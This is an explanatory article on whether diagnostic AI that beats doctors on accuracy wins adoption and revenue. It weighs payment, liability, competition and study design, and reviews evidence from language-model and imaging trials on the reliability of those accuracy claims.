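# Does AI that outperforms doctors change the market for diagnostic vendors, and what evidence must come first?

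## Why does an accurate AI system not sell itself?

Diagnostic AI is software that detects, classifies or measures disease from medical data, such as X-rays and other scans, photographs of the retina, tissue slides, heart tracings, or a patient's account of symptoms. Vendors have sold simple versions since the 1990s. In the past decade, newer systems have beaten doctors on many tests of diagnosis, but few of the resulting products are in routine use or earn large revenues.

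A diagnostic vendor sells tests or AI diagnostic software to hospitals, clinics, screening programmes or patients. Most of the software does one narrow job. According to Deena Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (2025), the typical radiology model answers one question about one type of image, such as whether a chest CT shows a lung nodule. A radiologist would have to switch between dozens of these models to get help with a whole day's work. Companies such as Annalise.ai, Lunit, Aidoc and Qure.ai sell software that detects disease on scans, and some products also move urgent cases to the top of the radiologist's list or draft a report. A few, including the eye-disease screener IDx-DR, work without a doctor reading the image. By Mousa's count, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices including diagnostic software, had cleared more than 700 radiology models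 by 2025, about three-quarters of all medical AI devices. Roughly 60 percent of the models deal with stroke, breast cancer or lung cancer, which together account for a minority of American scans.

The large, general-purpose AI models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini also compete with these products. They were not built for one specific medical task, but patients and doctors now ask them diagnostic questions every day.

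### What an accuracy figure measures

Researchers judge a diagnostic test against a reference standard, which is the method used to establish what the patient had, such as a biopsy, follow-up over some years, or the agreement of an expert panel. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the test flags, and specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it does not flag. A vendor can usually trade one for the other. For example, setting the software to flag more cases catches more disease but also flags more healthy people.

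Headlines about AI beating doctors often rest on the software's standalone performance, measured with no doctor involved. In these comparisons, the software scored higher than a particular group of doctors on a particular task and set of cases, and the result can change with different doctors or cases. Mousa reports that performance can fall by as much as 20 percentage points on data from hospitals other than the ones where developers trained the model, so a careful buyer has to test the product again at its own site.

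What a gain in accuracy means for a buyer depends on how many people have the disease. Consider a hypothetical cancer-screening programme in which 700 of the 100,000 people screened have cancer. If new software raises sensitivity from 74% to 80%, the programme finds 560 of the cancers instead of 518, a gain of 42. If the software also lowers specificity by one percentage point, 993 more of the 99,300 people without cancer receive a false alarm, about 24 for every extra cancer found. The vendor can truthfully advertise the 42 extra cancers found, but the programme's manager has to provide the radiologists, clinic time and biopsies to follow up the 993 extra false alarms.

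We also can't tell from the 42 cancers whether anyone is better off. Some would have been found at the next screen while still curable, and some might never have caused harm. Evidence that a test improves patients' care or health is called clinical utility, and it is separate from evidence of accuracy. A common measure of accuracy in AI papers is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which summarises how well software separates the sick from the healthy. Khan, Sauve and colleagues (2026) write in *The Patient/Industry Trade-off in Medical Artificial Intelligence* that this statistic evaluates performance over all patients at once and does not represent the gains and losses of any individual. They use the term "AI chasm", coined by Pearse Keane and Eric Topol in 2018, for the distance between an algorithm's accuracy and its significance in the clinic.

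*Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD* (2026) describes a recent trial in Kenyan primary care clinics in which decision support from a language model improved how clinicians documented diagnoses and treatment plans, but had no effect on treatment failure, the primary outcome. Ranji, a physician, compares this with decades of work on hospital quality, in which managers raised scores on measurable steps of care and sometimes found that patients did no better.

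### From a good result to revenue

Four decisions, made by different people, stand between a good result and a vendor's income. A regulator permits the sale. A site, such as a hospital or a chain of clinics, buys the software. Clinicians at the site run it and act on its output. An insurer, a government, the patient, or the site itself then pays for that use.

Approval at one step toward a sale does not guarantee approval at the next. Pfeffer, Hoff and Shah (2024), in *Why AI Is Good for Our Health but May Hurt Our Wallets*, attribute much of the problem to American regulators and payers deciding separately, and to hospital information-technology budgets that they call "anemic". A vendor may therefore have FDA authorization for a product that no insurer will pay for and no hospital has budgeted for.

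For a product sold by the use, the steps after permission fit into a short formula:

revenue = eligible tests × share at sites that bought × share on which the software is run × price

A second illustration also uses invented figures. Doctors order 10 million eligible tests a year. Sites that bought the software carry out 20% of them, or 2 million. Staff at those sites use the software on 60% of those tests, or 1.2 million. The vendor charges $5 for each test on which the software is used, so it earns $6 million. The table changes one assumption at a time.

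| Illustration | Tests | Share at sites that bought | Share on which the software is run | Price | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 10 million | 20% | 60% | $5 | $6 million |
| Twice the share at buying sites | 10 million | 40% | 60% | $5 | $12 million |
| Staff run it more often | 10 million | 20% | 90% | $5 | $9 million |
| Price falls to $1 | 10 million | 20% | 60% | $1 | $1.2 million |
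| Sensitivity rises from 74% to 80%, nothing else changes | 10 million | 20% | 60% | $5 | $6 million |

Accuracy is not one of the four terms, so it matters only if it changes one of them. It could lead more hospitals to buy the software, doctors to use it more often, an insurer to agree to a higher price, or a regulator to let the vendor sell it for a wider group of patients.

Real values for these terms are hard to find. In *Patterns of Artificial Intelligence Adoption by Hospitals*, Goldfarb, He and Teodoridis (2025) put the share of US hospitals adopting AI at 27 percent based on a survey about operational uses, 14 percent based on records of staff with AI skills, and 8 percent based on research publications. None of these figures measures purchases of diagnostic software. Mousa cites a 2024 estimate that 48 percent of radiologists use AI at all in their practice. That share includes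 radiologists who run one tool on a few scans a week, so the market may be smaller than it suggests.

The spread of mammography software probably owed more to an insurance payment than to any benefit clinics could see in their patients. In 1998 the FDA approved computer-aided detection, an early kind of program that marks suspicious areas on a mammogram. Early trials favoured it, and the claim of better accuracy helped open the market. From 2001 Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, paid radiologists $7 more for each screening mammogram they read with the software. By 2010, Mousa writes, they were using it on about 74 percent of the country's mammograms. But a study of 430,000 mammograms from 43 community clinics found that the seven clinics that had adopted the software did 20 percent more biopsies and detected no more cancer. Medicare stopped the extra payment in 2018.

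### The case that accuracy is not enough

In the spring of 2026, Eric Topol, a cardiologist who has long argued for AI in medicine, listed in *The Paradox of Medical AI Implementation* several image-reading systems that American medicine has not widely adopted despite years of research. More than 100 million Americans have an eye exam each year, typically with a photograph of the retina. Software can estimate the risk of many diseases from that photograph, but almost nobody receives the estimate because nobody pays for it or organises it. AI-assisted colonoscopy has not become standard practice either, despite 44 randomised trials. In a study of pancreatic cancer published that April, AI found 73% of hidden tumours on scans, compared with 39% for radiologists, with a median lead time of 475 days.

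Chatbots, by contrast, are already widely used. Topol cites surveys in which 12% of American adults, about 40 million people, use one every day, and between 32% and 73% have asked one about health in the past year. Many doctors use them too. But he found very little evidence of how this use affects patients' health, since most studies rely on written cases, simulations or actors. He recommends putting the proven imaging tools to use and running proper trials of the chatbots.

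The four decisions help explain the contrast. A person who types symptoms into a chatbot needs no purchasing committee, no radiologist willing to change a routine and no insurer. Topol notes that much chatbot use extends ordinary web search and falls outside regulation. Chatbot makers had to persuade only the user, whom they often charged nothing, while a vendor of mammography software must persuade four parties. Topol's example from China fits this explanation. He writes that hospitals there are beginning to run a pancreatic-cancer detector called PANDA routinely on CT scans that doctors ordered for other reasons. He does not say how many hospitals do this, but if he is right, a similar technical achievement is spreading under one set of institutions while going unused under another.

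Stated as premises, the argument that accuracy alone does not produce adoption runs as follows:

1. A vendor earns revenue from a diagnostic product only if a regulator permits the sale, a site buys, clinicians use the product, and someone pays.
2. Separate parties take these decisions, and each has its own budget, risks and interests.
3. Each party needs something besides accuracy before agreeing: safety in the intended use, savings or new income, protection from lawsuits, or a benefit to patients worth paying for.
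4. A test in which AI outperforms doctors does not by itself supply any of these.
5. Therefore outperformance alone does not produce adoption or revenue. It does so only where it changes one of the decisions.

Hardly anyone disputes that the four decisions exist, so the argument depends on whether the parties need more than accuracy and whether a good test result gives them the rest of what they need.

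Economists have mostly supported those claims but disagree about who or what the obstacle is. Agrawal, Gans and colleagues (2024), in *Introduction to "The Economics of Artificial Intelligence"*, summarise conference papers that variously identify it as incentives, management, data or regulation. Dranove and Garthwaite (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence, the Evolution of the Healthcare Value Chain*, blame health care's long-standing institutions, particularly doctors. Doctors make most medical decisions, and diagnostic software could let lower-paid staff take over much of their practice, so a vendor needs the agreement of the people its product threatens. Nikhil Sahni, David Cutler and their co-authors reject the idea that the way doctors are paid is the barrier. They blame management, within hospitals and across the industry, and expect that trials and case studies showing clinical and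 operational value could overcome that barrier.

A vendor's best response depends on which explanation is right. Better evidence should sell the product if managers are unconvinced, but a larger lead over doctors could increase resistance if doctors feel threatened. Agrawal and colleagues also quote Mark Sendak and two colleagues, who had put more than 15 AI tools into practice at Duke Health, as saying that most uses of AI by health systems "do not generate financial value". Sendak's team found this especially true where insurers pay a fee for each service, because a hospital paid that way earns little by avoiding one.

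Mousa reaches a similar conclusion from the labour market. American hospitals offered a record 1,208 training posts in diagnostic radiology in 2025, nine years after the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that medical schools should stop training radiologists. Mousa gives three reasons why radiologists are still in demand: models do worse in hospitals than on benchmarks, regulators and insurers resist fully autonomous reading, and reading images is only part of the job. In a study of staff radiologists at three hospitals in 2012, reading images took up 36 percent of their time. That figure is old, and radiologists who read remotely surely spend more of the day on images. Still, a hospital that buys software for one finding on one kind of scan keeps paying the radiologist for everything else, so the software is an added cost.

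### The case that a large lead changes the market

All of this evidence comes from a period when AI's lead was modest, new or confined to narrow tasks. Suppose the lead becomes large and beyond dispute, with software missing half as many cancers as radiologists do in hospital after hospital. The opposing view is that a hospital without the software then has to answer to the courts, its patients and its competitors, and that at some point refusing the software does the hospital more harm than adopting it.

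Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau make the legal part of the argument most fully in their law review article *When AIs Outperform Doctors* (2019). They argue that once a machine is demonstrably better than human diagnosticians, existing American malpractice law will oblige hospitals to use it. They start from *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), in which Judge Learned Hand held a tug's owners negligent for sending it to sea without a working radio to receive storm warnings, although most of the trade did without one. Hand reasoned that a whole trade can lag behind, and that a court may rule that it has. In a later case, he wrote that leaving out a precaution is negligent if the precaution would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent.

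Doctors long escaped this rule because courts asked only whether they had followed the custom of their profession. That protection has weakened, and by 2009 almost half of American states judged doctors by what is reasonable rather than by what most doctors do. Froomkin and colleagues argue that the pressure to adopt superior software would be very strong in those states, because software arrives as a service over a network. A hospital needs no new machine on site and the patient undergoes no new procedure, so the cost in Hand's comparison stays small.

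The article's precedents are impressive, though not all for the reason it gives. According to the article, courts very quickly required X-rays for suspected fractures, but the cases in its footnotes show that this took decades. In 1910 a Washington court declined to treat the lack of an X-ray as negligence in itself, in 1928 an Oregon court accepted that it could establish a case, and the duty was clearly settled by 1961. The automated defibrillator was accepted faster. About ten years passed between the first clinical articles and 1988, when a working group of the American Heart Association endorsed it for first responders. But that acceptance came from studies of patients' survival followed by an official endorsement, so it depended on evidence of clinical utility and an institution that acted on it. Electronic fetal monitoring is the better precedent for a vendor that wants quick adoption.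 Early studies suggested it would halve deaths during labour, the monitor became standard, and lawyers kept winning verdicts over it after later research had undermined that claim. American doctors now use it in about 85 percent of births.

Froomkin and colleagues also name the main economic obstacle to their prediction. Unless the software replaces some other expense, "the human doctor being the natural target", it adds to the costs of a hospital already under pressure to cut them. *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an August 2026 JAMA essay by Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla, argues that where AI alone is consistently better than doctors alone, a doctor who checks its work tends to make the result worse. If that is right, the obstacle disappears, because a hospital could drop the doctor's review and both improve accuracy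 and save a salary. Some hospital leaders are already thinking along these lines. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, said in 2026 that AI could replace a great many radiologists at once if regulation permitted, according to AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn't remove risk*, which disputes his claim.

The remaining pressure to buy comes from patients and rival hospitals, and the evidence for it comes from surgical robots. Horn, Sacarny and Zhou (2022), in *Technology Adoption and Market Allocation*, studied prostate cancer surgery, where the robotic method became the dominant form of intensive treatment in six years. They compared changes in patient numbers over the same period at hospitals that acquired a robot and hospitals that did not. Hospitals that bought a robot attracted more patients. The effect on the whole local market was smaller, so part of the gain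 came from neighbouring hospitals. Chen, Hu and colleagues, in *Effect of regional hospital competition and hospital financial status*, examined 221,637 patients at 1,370 American hospitals and noted that robotic surgery had spread rapidly "despite the lack of efficacy data". Becker's Hospital Review's *Study suggests link between robot-assisted surgery and regional hospital competition* reports that stronger competition was associated with more robotic surgery for all five operations in the study.

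These pressures would reinforce each other, because each hospital that adopts the software makes its use more customary, which increases the other hospitals' legal risk and gives their patients an alternative. In the revenue illustration, if the share of tests at buying sites and the share of those tests on which staff run the software both rose to 90%, the vendor's income would rise from $6 million to $40.5 million without any new insurer fee.

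Critics dispute each step of this argument. On liability, Amelie Berz (2026) responds to Froomkin and colleagues for English law in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*. An English doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts the practice and that opinion has a logical basis. A court can therefore reject an outdated consensus, but Berz argues that better average performance does not by itself create a duty to use a machine. In Berz's view, the duty arises only when an institution has endorsed the system and the doctor has enough information to judge its output for the particular patient, partly because a good average can hide harm to a minority of patients. In the United States, the law professor David Simon says in Physicians Practice's *Tech at warp speed* (2026) that the duty depends on how widely doctors already use the technology. If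 Simon is right, the threat of lawsuits speeds up adoption only after something else has started it. Mousa reports that standard malpractice insurance contracts now often cover only readings that a licensed physician has reviewed, which discourages leaving the doctor out.

The surgical robot is an imperfect guide to patient demand for diagnostic AI. Hospitals already earned a fee for every prostate operation, so each patient the robot attracted brought in money. Patients could also tell whether they were choosing robotic surgery, but few know which software, if any, reads their scans. They may prefer a person to AI, too. John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, told Axios in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) that nobody with chest pain wants a language model to treat them in an emergency room. Emanuel concedes that the public forgives deadly mistakes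 by people more readily than those by machines.

In an interview with Ron Southwick (2026), *Ezekiel Emanuel: 'We're going to have autonomous clinical AI'*, Emanuel also said that regulation, liability and payment must all be resolved before AI comes into widespread use, and that "none of them are set up". So even a leading advocate of autonomous AI accepts that accuracy is not enough, and differs from the sceptics on how quickly these obstacles will be resolved. Two of the essay's four authors have a financial interest in the outcome. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) notes that Vinod Khosla has invested in OpenAI and in the virtual-care company Curai Health, which Neal Khosla runs. The essay also acknowledges that most of its evidence comes from simulated cases, and Topol replied that the claim of superiority "remains unproven".

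### What evidence would decide between them

The most direct evidence on this dispute would come from trials in ordinary care that compared doctors alone, doctors with AI and AI alone, and measured patient outcomes. Sales after such a trial would be as informative as its result. If a product clearly improved health but hospitals did not buy it until an insurer created a payment, that would strongly support the first argument. If hospitals bought it at their own expense, that would strongly support the second. Emanuel complains that the lack of rules on liability and payment also delays the trials, which makes this evidence slow to arrive.

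A judgment against a doctor or hospital for failing to use AI, at a time when most of the profession did not use it either, would be good evidence for the legal mechanism. Until a court rules, researchers can present cases to mock jurors. AJMC (2026) covers one such study, on how radiologists' use of AI affects the risk of malpractice claims, and cautions that the study's findings cannot predict real-world outcomes. Sara Gerke, a law professor quoted in the same Physicians Practice article as Simon, cites research in which potential jurors saw following an AI recommendation as reasonable even when it departed from the standard of care. That would lower doctors' legal risk when they use AI, but it would not make them liable for not using it.

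Researchers could measure whether diagnostic AI attracts patients with the method Horn and colleagues used for robots. They would compare the change in patient numbers at hospitals that announce diagnostic AI with the change over the same period at hospitals that make no announcement. If patients do not switch hospitals, competition for patients gives hospitals little reason to buy the AI.

Experiments can test whether doctors' resistance to AI has anything to do with its accuracy. In *AI adoption by human experts*, Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026) gave 372 Danish primary care doctors written cases of possible urinary tract infection, together with a diagnostic signal. Some doctors saw the signal labelled as an AI prediction and others as the result of a familiar dipstick test. The signal was equally accurate for everyone, so any difference in how far the doctors followed it must come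 from the label. A large difference would mean that vendors cannot win over clinicians by raising sensitivity alone.

To test whether payment affects how much an AI system is used, the fee has to change while the product stays the same. Medicare's $7 payment for mammography software, which began in 2001 and was withdrawn in 2018, comes close to that experiment. A comparable test of accuracy would need a product whose lead over doctors grew sharply while its fee stayed the same, and a count of how many more scans it read at each site.

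## Where has AI outperformed doctors, and how firm are the results?

The evidence that AI outperforms doctors is strongest in two areas. General-purpose language models now score higher than many doctors at diagnosing from written information, and specialised software has beaten groups of radiologists at finding certain cancers on scans. In both areas, the size of the lead depends heavily on the cases and doctors studied and on how the researchers established what each patient had.

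### Diagnosis from written cases and hospital records

The most prominent comparison of a language model with doctors appeared in *Science* in April 2026. *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) reports six experiments on OpenAI's o1 series. Five tested o1-preview, an early version released in September 2024, on written cases. The sixth tested the finished o1 model on the records of real emergency patients.

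The first experiment tested the model on 143 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Its list of possible diagnoses included the right one in 78.3% of cases and ranked it first in 52%. On 101 of the cases, the model did better than doctors had in an earlier study. Some of the cases might have been in its training data, but its accuracy on cases published after its training ended (73.5%) was not significantly lower than on older ones (79.8%).

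On 20 teaching cases, physicians graded how well each answer set out its reasoning. The model earned perfect scores on 78 of 80 answers, attending physicians (fully trained) on 28 of 80, and residents (still in training) on 16 of 72. On five cases about what to do next for a patient, the model's median score was 89%, compared with 34% for doctors using ordinary reference material.

The paper's abstract states that the model outperformed doctors in all the experiments, which slightly overstates the results. On the teaching cases, the model did not list significantly more of the dangerous diagnoses that a doctor must not miss. It scored 97% against 74% for doctors on six cases that researchers have kept unpublished so that no model could memorise them, but six cases are too few to rule out chance (p = 0.055). In an experiment on estimating the probability of disease before and after a test,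 it did about as well as the older GPT-4. The doctors' scores in all five written experiments also came from earlier studies, so nobody graded the doctors and the model side by side without knowing which was which. *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, a response to the paper by allenlimd, argues that the 55-point gap on the five management cases cannot be clearly attributed to the model being better. The graders awarded points from a checklist, which can favour longer answers.

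The emergency experiment is the most convincing of the six. It covered 76 patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The model and two attending physicians each listed up to five possible diagnoses at three points in each patient's care, using only what the record contained at that point. Two other physicians scored the lists without being told whether a physician or the model had written them, and they could rarely guess. The table shows the share of patients for whom a list contained the correct diagnosis or something very close to it.

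| Point of care | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage on arrival | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| First assessment by an emergency doctor | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

The model's lead over the better physician was nine patients at triage and only two at admission, when the record held more information. The differences were statistically significant at the first two points but not the third. The two scorers gave the same mark only 54% of the time, so the marking involved a good deal of judgement. Both physicians in the comparison specialised in internal medicine, not emergency medicine, and neither saw the patients. Brodeur and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept, because emergency doctors often care less about the exact diagnosis than about who needs treatment now and who can go home.

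The published article is worded more cautiously than its first version. *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, December 2024) reported nearly the same results and described the model's abilities as superhuman. The title published in *Science* omits that word.

### Cancer on scans

The pancreatic cancer result that Topol cites comes from REDMOD, software that a Mayo Clinic team developed to find texture patterns in the pancreas that are too subtle for the eye. BMJ Group, which publishes the journal *Gut*, described the study in April 2026. The researchers collected CT scans from 219 patients who were diagnosed with pancreatic cancer between three months and about three years later. Radiologists had originally seen no sign of the disease in any of these scans. For comparison, the team used scans from 1,243 people who did not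 develop the cancer within three years.

In a separate test set, the software flagged 73.0% of future pancreatic cancers, while two specialist abdominal radiologists flagged 38.9%, according to GI & Hepatology News' *AI model flags pancreatic cancer on CT*. The median lead time was 475 days. The gap was wider on scans taken more than two years before diagnosis, at 68% to 23%, but that comparison included few patients.

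The researchers chose scans on which a radiologist had already seen nothing, so the 39% measures how often two more radiologists noticed something that a colleague had not, rather than how often radiologists find pancreatic cancer. Such scans are a fair test of software meant to give a second look, but any group of radiologists would do poorly on cases selected this way.

False alarms are the bigger obstacle. The software's specificity was 81.1%, and the radiologists did better in some comparisons. About 15% of the people in the study went on to have pancreatic cancer, far more than in any group a hospital would screen. If a hospital scanned 10,000 people at raised risk and 1% of them had a hidden cancer, software with the published accuracy would find 73 of the 100 cancers and flag 1,871 healthy people, about 26 for each cancer found. Ajit Goenka, the study's senior author, told GI & Hepatology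 News that there is no agreed procedure for following up flagged patients, and that nobody has tested the software at realistic disease rates. The team is preparing a prospective study called AI-PACED.

For cancers that radiologists can see, the best comparison is PANORAMA, published in *The Lancet Oncology* as *Artificial intelligence and radiologists in pancreatic cancer detection*. In the study, 68 radiologists and an AI system read CT scans from 391 patients, 144 of whom had cancer confirmed from tissue samples. The area under the curve, the usual summary of accuracy, was 0.92 for the AI and 0.88 for the pooled radiologists. According to OncoDaily's *Findings from the PANORAMA study*, the researchers planned in advance to test first for non-inferiority, meaning that the AI was not worse than the radiologists by more than 0.05, and to test whether it was better only if it passed.

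PANORAMA's radiologists came from 12 countries, so its result generalises better than one based on two radiologists at one centre. But they worked without the patient histories or earlier scans they would normally have, and the AI's lead of 0.04 might shrink if those were available. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Pancreatic Cancer* discusses this study alongside the one on PANDA, a detector that some Chinese hospitals now run. PANDA's sensitivity was 34.1% above the average radiologist's, and its specificity was 99.9% in a retrospective check on 20,530 consecutive patients. At that rate, PANDA would raise roughly 20 false alarms among 20,000 healthy people, whereas REDMOD, which looks for a much fainter signal, would raise nearly 3,800. The review found no evidence that either PANDA or the PANORAMA system leads to earlier diagnosis, more operations that remove the tumour, or longer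 survival.

### Newer models against doctors

By the time *Science* published the o1 study, OpenAI had replaced the model more than once. Topol notes that o1 handles only text, while GPT-5.5, the current model that spring, could also read images. Such delays are normal because peer review is slow, and they give enthusiasts an excuse to blame any poor result on an old model. Topol says these enthusiasts should test the new model and quickly publish the result as a preprint.

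Some groups now do this, and in their results AI compares less well with doctors on images than it does on written cases. Radiology's Last Exam, a set of difficult scans from the CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India, first appeared in September 2025. Radiologists diagnosed 83% of the cases correctly, trainees 45%, and the best model about 30%. Within three months, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had overtaken the trainees with a score of 57%, according to *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*.

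A second edition in 2026 tested 16 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol Pro, on 200 cases. According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, the most accurate model came close to the radiologists in the number of correct diagnoses. The main score also took confidence into account: a confident correct answer earned full points, a confident wrong answer lost as many, and "I don't know" scored zero. The radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000, and the highest-scoring model, Claude Fable 5, scored 758. So general-purpose models were nearly as accurate as specialists on these images, but their confidence was a less reliable guide to whether they were right. That reliability matters more than accuracy to a hospital that wants software to handle the easy cases and pass on the rest.

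AI models continue to outperform doctors in text-based comparisons. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (Nkansah, Plotnitskaya and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with eight Polish doctors on 150 simulated consultations, in which each had to question the patient before giving a diagnosis. The doctors' first-choice diagnosis matched the reference diagnosis in 57.0% of cases. All four general-purpose models did better, with Gemini 3.1 Pro at 66.7%, GPT-5.6-sol at 70.7%, Claude Opus 5 at 74.0% and Kimi K3 at 78.7%. Doctorina, a commercial product built on language models, scored highest at 82.0%. However, most of the researchers work for the company behind Doctorina, and the patients were invented. Doctorina's lead over Kimi K3 was also small enough to be chance, so it is weak evidence that the product is worth a higher price than a general-purpose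 model.

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with 101 American generalists, using 100 real requests for advice that doctors had sent to specialists at an academic hospital. Panels of specialists rated thousands of possible actions for benefit and harm. Many of the AI systems scored higher than the generalists, including those who had AI help. Depending on the model, the AI's advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, mostly because it left out something important. Doing nothing would have carried that risk in 37% of cases. The study supports the claim that current models give better advice than generalists on questions that generalists find hard, but it did not compare the models with the specialists who normally answer such questions.

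### What makes a lead robust

AI's lead over doctors is robust if it holds under the conditions in which a buyer will use it. Researchers usually include a much higher proportion of sick people than a clinic would see, because otherwise they would need enormous samples. In PANORAMA's reader study, 37% of the patients had cancer. Written cases also differ from practice, because a clinician has usually already picked out the relevant facts, which is part of the work of diagnosis. Nkansah and colleagues cite earlier research in which language models did worse than doctors on cases drawn from real patient data, and worse still when they had to gather the information step by step.

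An overall result can also hide failures in some groups of patients. The REDMOD paper acknowledges that its patients were not ethnically diverse. Even a large study may include too few patients from a group to measure the AI's accuracy for them reliably. If a tenth of PANORAMA's 144 cancer patients belonged to a minority, that group would have about 14 people, and one more missed cancer would lower its measured sensitivity by about seven percentage points.

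Language models are also weak in that a harmless change to the question can change their answer. *CaseScope* (2026), a November test of diagnosis from pathology images, gave models ten possible answers for each case and then repeated the question with the answers in different orders. Four proprietary models chose correctly in 57.3% to 78.3% of cases when asked once, but only 31.9% to 61.7% when a case counted only if the model was right in all ten orders. Wu and colleagues found that every model did worse when doctors altered details of a case in ways that should not have affected the advice. When Doctorina was run twice on the same 150 patients, its two diagnoses were both right or both wrong for only 128 of them, although its overall lead over the doctors hardly changed. REDMOD was somewhat steadier and gave the same answer on 90% to 92% of repeat scans. Doctors are inconsistent too, so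 a fair study would also show them some cases twice.

The choice of doctors matters as much as the choice of cases. Each of the eight Polish doctors saw 30 patients, and Doctorina led the best of them by two patients and the weakest by 14. A rural clinic with no specialist could reasonably compare the software with the average doctor, but a cancer centre should compare it with its own staff. Nkansah and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis of 83 studies that found no detectable difference between generative AI and doctors overall, though the AI did worse than expert doctors. Of those studies, 76% were rated at high risk of bias.

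Imaging software usually produces a score and flags a patient when the score passes a threshold. Researchers who choose that threshold after seeing the results can pick the one that makes their system look best. The area under the curve avoids this choice by averaging performance over all thresholds, but a clinic can use only one, and two systems with the same area may perform differently at that threshold. A buyer should therefore look for sensitivity and specificity at a threshold that the researchers fixed before the test.

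### When doctors decide what the truth is

All of these comparisons need a reference standard, and in many studies it is the opinion of other doctors. Suppose five radiologists examine each X-ray, the majority decides whether the patient has pneumonia, and the researchers score the software against that decision. If the panel is wrong and the software is right, the software's answer counts as an error. The best the software can do is agree with the panel every time, so this design can never show that it is better than the panel.

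The software can still beat an individual radiologist who was not on the panel, but that result is easy to misread. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Human AI Parity Under Uncertainty*, work out what to expect. Let *p* be the probability that any one expert sides with the majority. Another expert of equal skill will then agree with the reference on a share *p* of cases on average:

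expected accuracy of an expert = *p*

If experts agree with the majority 90% of the time, another expert has a 99% chance of scoring at least 80 out of 100. If they agree only 60% of the time, that chance is about 1 in 60,000. When agreement is near 50%, an expert scores no better than someone tossing a coin. A score of 60% may therefore come from an excellent radiologist reading ambiguous images.

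AI can appear to match or beat radiologists when the experts who set the reference answers disagree. Elangovan and colleagues tested this on 500 chest X-rays from Stanford, comparing AI models with three radiologists against a reference set by five others. They used the F1 score, which combines sensitivity with the share of positive calls that are correct. For an enlarged heart, Gemini 3 scored 0.66 overall and the three radiologists 0.68, but the model was 0.35 behind on the images where all five reference radiologists agreed. For tubes and other medical devices, the radiologists' score fell from 0.98 on the clearest images to 0.72 on the most disputed, where the models scored about 0.76. The models' apparent lead existed only where the experts could not agree on the right answer. Buyers should ask for separate results on the cases with high agreement.

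To show that software is better than experts, researchers need a reference that does not depend on expert opinion, such as a biopsy or the patient's later medical history. But biopsies hurt and can cause complications, so doctors rarely perform them on people whose tests look normal. As a result, researchers know what happened mainly to the patients somebody flagged.

Suppose 100 people in a large group have cancer. The software and the doctors both flag 60 of them, the software alone flags another 20, the doctors alone flag another 10, and both miss the last 10. The software's true sensitivity is therefore 80% and the doctors' is 70%. The next table shows what a study would report under four different rules for who gets a biopsy.

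| Who has a biopsy | Cancers confirmed | Software's estimated sensitivity | Doctors' estimated sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 100 | 80 of 100 = 80% | 70 of 100 = 70% |
| Only people the doctors flagged | 70 | 60 of 70 = 86% | 70 of 70 = 100% |
| Only people the software flagged | 80 | 80 of 80 = 100% | 60 of 80 = 75% |
| People flagged by either | 90 | 80 of 90 = 89% | 70 of 90 = 78% |

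The second row describes many studies that use old hospital records, because the doctors' readings decided who had a biopsy. The better system looks worse because the 20 cancers that only the software found count as false alarms. Under the third rule, the software looks perfect. The fourth rule, a biopsy for everyone flagged by either the doctors or the software, still makes both sensitivities too high because it misses the 10 cancers that neither found. But it preserves the ratio between the two sensitivities, so it is a reasonable compromise when a study cannot biopsy everyone.

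In a prostate MRI study in *JAMA Network Open*, some patients with negative scans had no biopsy to confirm that they were free of cancer, according to Consultant360. Following patients for several years reveals many of the cancers that scans missed. Screening trials such as MASAI, which tested AI in mammography, count interval cancers, those diagnosed between a normal screening result and the next appointment. The REDMOD study also relied on later diagnoses, without which it could not have shown software outperforming radiologists. Follow-up is still imperfect, because some cancers are never found and others may have started after the scan.

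### A prostate system in new populations

Prostate MRI is a recent example of AI's lead over doctors changing when the software was used on new patients. The PI-CAI study compared AI with 62 radiologists from 20 countries. At the same rate of cancer detection, the AI produced 50% fewer false positives, according to UroToday's *PI-CAI Study Evaluates AI for Detecting Prostate Cancer on MRI* (2025). Based on that result, a hospital could expect the software to spare many men a biopsy.

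The team then trained a successor, PI-CAI-2B, on 18,471 scans and tested it on patients from three other trials. *What a Large Prostate MRI Study Reveals About AI* (Hall, 2026) reports the results, which appeared in *Radiology*. The area under the curve was between 0.84 and 0.89 in all three groups, so the software generalised well by the usual headline measure. But at a threshold meant to keep false alarms low, its results differed greatly between two groups of men who had come for screening. In one group of 390 men, it led to over 19% fewer unnecessary biopsies than the radiologists did and found a similar number of significant cancers. In the other group of 1,108 men, it found about 26% more high-grade cancers but more than doubled the unnecessary biopsies.

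The extra biopsies came with extra cancers detected, so the software was not simply less accurate, and some programmes might accept that trade-off. Part of the difference may also lie with the radiologists, since software will seem to recommend too many biopsies when compared with readers who already send few men for them. Still, a manager who bought it to reduce biopsies would have got more of them in the larger group, and could not have predicted this from the published area under the curve. The researchers concluded that the system was comparable to standard radiology readings, and they recommend that each site validate it locally and keep monitoring it as the mix of patients changes.

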